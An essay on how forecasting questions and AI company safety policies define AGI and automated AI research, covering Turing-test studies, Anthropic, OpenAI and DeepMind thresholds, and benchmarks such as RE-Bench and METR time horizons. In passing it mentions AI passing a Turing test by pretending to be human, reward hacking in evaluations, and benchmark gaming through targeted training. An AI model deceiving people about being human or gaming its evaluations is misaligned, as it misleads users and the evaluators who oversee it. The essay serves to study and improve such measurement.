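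The best evidence on current AI comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which circulated in 2025 and appeared in a journal in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

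| AI | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without them | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without them | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without them | 21% |

The character GPT-4.5 was told to play was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they chose the actual humans when it played this character, but the same model did badly without it. The result of a Turing test can therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance. A resolver who tested GPT-4.5 with plain instructions would have concluded that it failed.

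AI has passed the Turing test in the five-minute format. This doesn't satisfy the 2018 Loebner format, and it falls even further short of the two-hour test in question 5121. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most of the conversation was easy for a machine. The most accurate interrogators were those who said something bizarre or tried known tricks, such as telling the AI to ignore its instructions, and expert judges would use these methods from the first minute.

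Jones and Bergen also ran 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 also reached a pass rate of at least 50%, so the result doesn't depend on stopping after five minutes. At the pace of those games, though, a two-hour test would take about 175 messages per conversation, and the AI would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout while a judge looked for contradictions.

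*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing gave the five-minute figure in a prediction about machines around the year 2000. He never made it the standard. The paper's own experiment shows how hard it is to interpret a small test. An AI imitated one of the paper's authors in ten-minute chats with that person's friends and colleagues, who picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). Twenty rounds are too few to distinguish that result from guessing. An organizer would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 65%.

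The audio files in question 5121 could also help the judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of AI systems that talk aloud, human judges classified the dialogues correctly 73% of the time. This probably overstates how hard it is to fake a recorded message, because live speech has pauses and interruptions that reveal the machine. It still suggests that a system that passes in text might fail if a judge asks for a voice message.

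### A stricter Turing test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), written by the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, closes most of these gaps. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means the judges and the people they compare with the AI all have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means they all try to make the AI lose. In autumn 2025 the median forecast was May 2029, about two years later than the mid-2025 median for the weakly general system.

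Barnett's conditions are strict, but the pass mark is more lenient than it looks. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five participants, the AI only has to beat one of them. If judges couldn't tell the AI from the humans and ranked all six at random, it would avoid last place 83% of the time. With one participant, it would beat that person only 50% of the time. An organizer could therefore make the test much easier by inviting more people, so it would be worth fixing the number in advance.

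Barnett's question resolves only after someone publishes a credible report that an AI passed. Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the countdown clock on the site's AI page, refers readers to his criteria but resolves to the year in which an AI capable of passing first exists. The two dates could be several years apart if nobody stages the test. Manifold's version is closer to what people want to know, but if the test is never run, the market's creator has to estimate whether an AI would have passed.

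All these tests can also fail a system that is more capable than required. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot that won the last traditional Loebner contest, noted that someone who gave the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human. In Jones and Bergen's games, too, some interrogators correctly picked as the human the witness who didn't know something any AI should know. To pass, an AI has to hide much of its ability and claim to be a person. AI companies generally train their products not to do that, and a judge could expose an ordinary chatbot by making a request that it politely refuses. AGI could exist for years without passing unless somebody built a version to deceive people.

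Passing a Turing test is also no longer strong evidence of intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. Fluent conversation used to be a good sign of other abilities because only people could produce it.

### Other ways the criteria fail

Nobody has much reason to run the combined tests. AI companies publish scores that help sell their models, and a score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a forty-year-old video game, wouldn't help. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "no" specifically because of that game and the "unified" clause. The bet was a sensible prediction of how the question would resolve, but it had little to do with how capable AI would be.

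A developer could settle either Metaculus question without a demonstration, but only by stating that a system meets these criteria. Greg Brockman's suggestion that AGI might date from GPT-6 Astra isn't such a statement. There is also the separate problem of how far to trust a company that has something to gain from making one.

Scores can also reach the required level long before the broader ability exists. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said three of the four weak-AGI tests had been met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. If he is right, models from 2020 and 2023 met two of the criteria, yet the later one, GPT-4, scored only 27% on the Hendrycks definition of AGI. The people who chose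 the pronoun puzzles in 2020 reasonably expected that an AI that solved them would have common sense in general, but this turned out to be wrong.

A related worry is that a company could train one model on just the listed tasks. A critic on an online forum argued that someone could train GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting single neural network could also explain its answers, so it would meet the "unified" clause. It might be no better at anything else, and perhaps worse, since extra training on one task can weaken a model on others. Another participant replied that the clause exists to prevent this, because a unified system that can do four such different things would have to be general enough to do many more.

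The critic has the stronger argument. The clause excludes separate programs joined together, but it doesn't limit what the developer may train the system to do. Its description of a single system "applicable to many problems" would give a strict resolver some grounds to reject a model built for four tasks, but it doesn't specify any other problems to test the model on. The participant who defended the clause conceded the point and added that nobody seemed to be building such a model. That is true, and it makes the loophole less urgent, but a large prize for the first system to qualify would give developers a reason to build one. A better safeguard would be for the resolver to add a few tasks that the developer didn't know about in advance.

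Question 5121 also has the opposite weakness, because its model car task could delay a "yes" until long after AI had transformed office work. Robotics is advancing, so the delay may be short. Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't get a four-legged robot to do a set of tasks at all in August 2025, but that by May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) has since tested language models on other robots, including a robotic arm. But fitting small parts together in the right order is still much harder than steering a robot around a room. The 2030 median includes the time until a robot can build the car, which matters to anyone using it to plan for AI in offices.

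Finally, some forecasters may answer the headline and ignore the criteria. On another Metaculus question, 357 people gave a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Counted from September 2027, this puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and different people answered them. Someone could also coherently expect superintelligence before anyone has shown a robot building a model Ferrari. But it is hard to see why an AI that can chat, solve SAT problems and finish an Atari game should be 28 months from superintelligence, unless people are picturing something much more capable when they read "weak AGI".

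Traders on a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not be comfortable using the term AGI for the system that resolves Metaculus question 5121. None of the eight tests in the two questions requires AI research. The programming problems come closest, but they are short exercises with known answers. The forecast dates are therefore poor evidence about when AI could begin to improve itself.

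### Checking the models of late 2026

Suppose that a resolver had to apply question 3479 to GPT-6 Astra and its leading rivals in December 2026, using the early wording.

| Criterion | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-style Turing test | GPT-4.5 passed at 5 minutes and GPT-5 at 15, with ordinary people as judges | Met in the 2008 format; never tested in the 25-minute format |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | Mollick credited GPT-3 in 2020, and later models are far better readers | Almost certainly met, but the resolver needs a score for the same model that passes the other tests |
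| SAT mathematics from images | Mollick credited GPT-4, and GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks definition | Score met; limit on SAT exams in the training data probably not met |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, 24 rooms | Nobody appears to have published a qualifying run | Never tested |
| All four in one system | Mollick's tally uses three different models | Never tested |

The condition on SAT training data may be the hardest to satisfy, although it has nothing to do with ability. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, which surely includes more than ten SAT exams, and they seldom disclose exactly what they used. A strict resolver would have to reject every leading model or ask a company to train a new one without the exams. A more relaxed resolver would give the model a new exam, which serves the condition's purpose because the model can't have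 memorized the answers.

The Atari game is less certain. Astra did well enough on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles to show that it can learn the rules of a new game. But *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precise timing, and a model that takes several seconds over each move would need the game to pause. The criterion limits the hours of play but doesn't say whether pausing is allowed. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a model that has probably read descriptions of all the rooms. In an old forum thread, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, someone said it would be amusing if an AI failed only on the technicality of not playing this game, which is close to what has happened.

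The correct ruling in December 2026 is that the question remains open, mainly because evidence is missing. A leading company could probably pass the ability tests within a few weeks if it wanted to. The tests would be fairly cheap to run. Metaculus or a donor could hire a few dozen skilled judges for 25-minute conversations, commission a new SAT-style exam and pay for 100 hours of play. The AI might still fail at the game or under expert questioning, but forecasters would then be predicting its abilities rather than whether anyone will run the tests.

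## Setting criteria by the work of AI researchers

An AI could pass all eight tests in Metaculus' two AGI questions without ever improving another AI. Forecasters who worry mainly about recursive self-improvement would rather ask whether AI can do AI research as well as the staff of a leading AI company. Such a research-worker standard defines AGI, or a level of danger, by whether AI can do the job of a specified kind of AI researcher.

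People who care about AGI in the broader sense also have some reason to like this standard. A company whose AI could do research this well would use it to improve whatever AI still did badly, so the missing abilities might follow within a year or two. This assumes the self-improvement loop runs fast, and it would take longer if a missing ability required slow physical work, such as building and testing robots. To forecast a particular ability, such as running a hotel, it is better to ask about that ability directly.

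### What the job description leaves open

The work of AI researchers can serve as a fairly concrete standard, since such researchers exist and a company could list what they do, but the question's writer has to say which researcher the AI must match. An AI could match a recent graduate years before it matched the best person in the company. Job titles don't help much, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own use of AI, counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It also matters whether the AI has to replace one person or everyone, because if it replaced one junior researcher, the others could still catch its mistakes.

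The writer also has to say which parts of the job count. OpenAI used the research group Epoch AI's classification, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) did more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. This is weak evidence that they plan badly, because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a plan for a month of work may fit on one page while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An AI that did "most of the work" by volume might therefore make few of the decisions.

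A research job also lasts much longer than any test. An AI may complete a three-day experiment perfectly but fail to notice, four months into a project, that the whole idea was wrong. New employees learn on the job, so if an AI matches a recent graduate in the first week but never improves, a week-long trial and a year-long one would produce different results.

The comparison also depends on the tools each side has. An AI with ten times as much computing power as a human researcher could get better results from worse ideas. Human researchers also use AI, and if the AI has to beat people who have this help, the criterion gets harder to meet with every new model. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth.

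Cost limits can change the date when AI meets a criterion by a year or more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts AI as a substitute for the company's research staff if it costs no more than about five times as much. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, an AI that costs five times as much as the staff would take another 14 months to match their cost.

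Finally, the criteria have to specify how much help the AI may get. Of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. Junior researchers need help too, so a ban on all help would hold AI to a stricter standard than people. It would be fairer to allow the help that a person in the same job normally gets. Someone would then have to judge how much each intervention mattered, since one sentence from an experienced colleague can save a week's work.

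### Anthropic's changing threshold

AI companies have had to make these choices because their safety policies set thresholds at which they intend to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research since adding it in October 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two levels for AI research ability. An AI reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better methods. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power behind leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run added a factor of 3, for a combined increase of about 35-fold a year. The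 higher level meant two years of such progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

On February 10, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level wording in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where the only criterion was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

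This could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. The difference is large. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research in autumn 2026. Staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reported, but Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The staff may have overestimated their productivity, but even if they didn't, experiments take time and computing power however fast people work.

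An AI can meet the current version, from July 2026, in either of two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers within the cost limit. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress. The new rate must be double both the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research, and the rate it would expect without AI's help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

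The word "expect" makes sense in a safety policy, because a company that waits until progress has doubled may be too late to prepare. But a forecasting question with the same wording could resolve because Anthropic had made a forecast, which outsiders couldn't observe until Anthropic announced it.

Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count it as dramatic acceleration if AI only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI doubled it, the overall rate would be normal even though half the progress depended on AI. Anthropic reasons that the two effects might keep canceling each other out, so the trend gives no particular sign of taking off. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A question about whether Anthropic will say that a model has crossed the threshold should name the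 version of the policy, or the definition could change while people are still forecasting.

### OpenAI's levels and its research intern

In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline is how the researchers worked in 2024, so the threshold doesn't rise as their tools improve.

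OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet it. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is AI producing a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up this pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the actual step took about 20 weeks.

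*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" is. It also considers a fivefold speed-up too permissive, since Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Because progress compounds, the gap between factors of 2 and 5 is bigger than it looks. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a 9-fold increase in effective scaling, so a year at a factor of 2 brings a 9², or 81-fold, increase. A year at a factor of 5 would bring a 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, increase. Even three months at a factor of 5 would bring 15 months' worth of progress, and OpenAI would confirm only afterwards that it had reached its threshold.

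The critique proposes that OpenAI instead halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. This criterion is easier to measure, but the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicted time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. If the evaluators chose tasks like these, a model could pass the two-month mark years before AI could replace a researcher.

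OpenAI has also set itself two goals with dates. In 2025 it thought it could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It counted an AI as an intern if the AI could do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

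The announcement gave more detail about how much OpenAI used its agents than about how good their work was. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output. But OpenAI counted all the time that agents spent running, whether or not they produced anything useful.

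The human interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. But the four-to-eight-hour tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI doesn't state in the announcement what success rate an intern needs. A question that relied on OpenAI's own claim would have resolved as yes in September. If the question had required an outsider to confirm the result, the resolver would have had little evidence to use.

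The 2028 goal is vaguer. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Question writers would have to replace "less" with a limit that a resolver could check, such as one meeting a week with a human supervisor.

### Other wordings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. An AI reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one of them, which matters because an AI might be able to replace a team that tunes existing models long before it could replace one that looks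 for new designs.

The first milestone used by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The group's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, covers the whole research job, including choosing what to try.

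Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sets his criterion by what an AI can build instead of whose work it can do. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. That is about twice Redwood Research's probability for full automation by the same date. Some of the gap is probably real disagreement, but the difference in wording may explain part of it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* requires AI to advance the field without human help at least about as fast as the field would advance with human labor. Clark's wording sets no minimum speed, so an AI that needed three years to build a successor would meet it even if people could do it in six months.

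These criteria require AI to replace a worker, produce a stated result or speed up progress, and some can be met in more than one of these ways.

| Wording | What has to happen | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025, lower level | AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replaces a worker |
| Anthropic, May 2025, higher level | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, observed or projected | Raises the rate |
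| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles because of AI | Replaces workers, or raises the rate |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Adds workers, the nearest match being replacement |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | Replaces a worker, or raises the rate |
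| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can do the work of any team improving AI; separately, AI has substantially sped up progress | One level of each type |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | AI does all the coding of the best engineer, faster and more cheaply | Replaces a worker, in coding only |
| OpenAI, research intern | AI does well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction | Replaces a worker, in part |
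| Clark | AI could build its own successor with no human involved | Stated result |
| Redwood Research | AI advances the field alone about as fast as people would | Replaces all workers |

### How one system can pass and fail

The rate of AI progress can rise while people keep their jobs, as happened at Anthropic in late 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to passages that Zvi quotes, AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up, but mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working autonomously. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this crossed Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A forecasting question that required AI to replace the research staff would still have been open, because people remained in control of the research.

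The reverse could also happen. Suppose an AI could do everything that Anthropic's research staff do, at the same speed and three times the cost, and the company had no spare computing power for extra experiments. The AI would be a full substitute under the current policy, but progress wouldn't speed up, and Anthropic would have no financial reason to use it.

A superhuman coder might also speed up progress less than its name suggests. If AI instantly does work that used to take up a share f of a research project's time, and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If coding took up half of the project's time, the speed-up would be twofold. Coding would have to take up 80% of the time for the speed-up to reach OpenAI's fivefold level. This formula probably underestimates the effect, because researchers who could have any code written instantly would try ideas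 they would otherwise have skipped. But OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and hold back progress.

A company is unlikely to dismiss its researchers just to settle a question about whether AI can replace them, and a doubling in the rate of progress can have several causes. The question can instead name a specific result, which outsiders can usually check more easily, but it is hard to find a result that only good research could produce.

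### The speech-transcription question

A Metaculus question about AI that designs other AI shows how such criteria can go wrong. The question is when an AI will exist that could build a general-purpose programming system able to write a speech transcription program "from scratch". The transcription program has to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies most modern AI. According to the question's background notes, an AI this good at programming could presumably also design upgrades to itself, which would lead to recursive self-improvement.

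An AI can fulfill the request by assembling standard parts. It would download public collections of text and code, take a well-known neural network design and train a coding model by the usual method. The coding model would then write a short program, perhaps under 100 lines, that trains another standard network on public recordings of speech. Training the coding model would take so much computing power that few people could afford a demonstration. But the question requires only an AI that could comply with the request, and some commenters argued that one already existed.

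This process would produce two mediocre models with familiar designs, both probably much worse than the AI that started it. The background notes wrongly equate building a system to a specification with building a better one, which is the hard part of AI research. Even a new design would prove little, since a coding model can easily generate random networks that run but perform badly.

Some forecasters may have read "from scratch" as requiring a new kind of network. That reading would fit the background notes better, but the resolution criteria take precedence, and they don't require an improvement. The community forecast therefore mixes predictions of at least two different events, which might happen decades apart.

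Metaculus' related question *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) resolved as July 7, 2021, much earlier than its 170 forecasters expected. Their median was November 2026, and they put only a 25% chance on a date before late March 2023. AI may have advanced faster than they expected, or the criteria may have been easier to meet than they imagined. Either way, hardly anyone would date the start of recursive self-improvement to July 2021.

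A better version of the speech question would require the AI to improve on what people can do. For instance, the AI and a team of specialists could each get the same recordings, the same computing power and three months. The AI would pass if its transcriber made at least 20% fewer errors than theirs on new recordings. It could no longer pass just by assembling standard parts, but success wouldn't prove that it could improve large language models, because speech transcription is a narrow field with its own tricks. The result would be far more convincing if the AI had to beat the company's researchers at building the company's next leading model, but any AI that passed that test would also have built a more capable AI.

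## Testing AI research ability on set tasks

Testing an AI by having it build a company's next model might be dangerous, so evaluators mostly use bounded tests, in which an AI gets a fixed research problem and limited time and computing power. Nothing it produces goes into a model that a company plans to use.

### How evaluators build and run a test

Evaluators start with a piece of research work that one person could do alone. They write the instructions, supply the starting files and decide how to score the result. For example, the task might be to make a training program run faster without making the resulting model worse, scored by running time. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score, because they can then run hundreds of attempts cheaply and avoid disputes over the scores.

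METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group sets a human baseline. METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. METR still thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors start each task without any background, and an employee who already knew the code would finish sooner.

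To test a model, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds it the result of each step. They try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability before moving to the main set. METR runs each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks. Software breaks, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and reviewers have to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

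### RE-Bench and PaperBench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a training script, writing a fast program for a graphics chip, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. The starting solution to each task scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

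Whether AI or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the AI, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. A forecasting question about whether AI would "beat human experts on RE-Bench" could therefore have resolved either way in 2024, depending on how many hours its criteria specified.

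PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an AI can reproduce published research. The AI gets one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and has to write the code and run the experiments without looking at the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break the 20 projects into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model graded the results because experts would have taken far too long. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, averaged 21%. On a few of the papers, people with graduate training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%.

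PaperBench covers more of a researcher's job than RE-Bench does, but it doesn't test whether an AI can find a question worth asking or an approach that works, because the papers it uses already supply both.

Models have since far exceeded these results. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. METR has also tested models on a harder task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve on an already very fast version, with a budget of up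 to $10,000 per run.

METR used these runs to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The human cost is very uncertain, since it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimate. The runs also used a single well-optimized project, which may be unusually hard to improve. But this kind of test has an advantage over a pass mark, because a better model can always gain a little more speed.

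### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who worked at METR, proposed the time horizon as a way to turn passes and failures on many tasks into one number. They used RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and 66 short tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the method fits a curve to each model's results:

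success probability = logistic(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the part in the inner brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. For longer tasks that part is negative, so the probability falls below 50%, at a rate set by the slope.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes (70 minutes). These two figures are enough to work out its expected success on a 40-hour task:

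1. The logistic function gives 80% when x = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386.
2. The slope is therefore 1.386 / (ln 719 − ln 70) = 0.595.
3. A 40-hour task takes 2,400 minutes, so x = 0.595 × (ln 719 − ln 2,400) = −0.717.
4. The probability of success is logistic(−0.717), or about 33%.

The same calculation gives the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | Expected success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
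| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 160 hours | 18% |

The bottom of the table is less reliable than the top because METR had few tasks as long as 40 hours to check it against. A model with a 33% success rate can also have very different chances on different tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting a model try again therefore helps less than the average suggests. If the model had a one-in-three chance on every task, five tries would be enough to solve 87% of them.

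Whether a forecasting question requires 50% or 80% success can greatly affect when it resolves. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times as long as its 80% horizon. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest tasks the best models can do have been doubling in length about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues and the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, a question that requires 80% success will resolve about a year later than one that requires 50%.

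In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that people were alarmed by a graph that required only 50% success, when the main problem with such AI has been its reliability. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI can replace an employee whose work nobody checks, but it is weaker for AI research that a computer can check, since a company could run many attempts at speeding up a program and keep the ones that worked. METR expects the 50% and 80% horizons to follow similar trends, but commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they had begun to diverge. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was close to the earlier trend, while its 50% horizon had jumped. This may be because measurement noise had inflated the 50% figure.

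### Why the best models are hard to tell apart

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which it fails half the time, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails. If it passes nearly everything, the test is saturated, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. One or two more passes can then move the estimate by many hours.

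METR (2026) had tried to prevent this in January by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This helped at first, lowering the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If the long tasks take twice as long as METR thinks, the horizons of the best models could be nearly twice as long too. Opus 4.6 came out the week after the enlargement, and METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described the new collection as already nearly saturated. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

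Changing the tasks also changes the scores of old models. The new collection raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of an early GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures. A forecasting question that relies on METR's time horizon should therefore name the version of the test and state what happens if METR replaces it.

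Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post by a METR employee, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, the labor would cost $480,000, so the higher figure presumably allows for scarcer specialists or failed attempts. Either amount is small for a leading AI company. Time may be the harder constraint, since each attempt takes a specialist most of a working week and new models come out every few months.

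A small number of tasks also makes the result easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time of publication, many of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company that trained its model on similar problems could raise its score without making the model much better at research. The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this on purpose, but they have good commercial reasons to train on such problems anyway.

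In November METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could do work on the new tasks that takes a person about a week, but most of the human times were estimates. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Astra's horizon is too close to 40 hours to tell whether it has passed that threshold, so the answer to a question that uses it could depend on someone's guess about how long a task would take a person.

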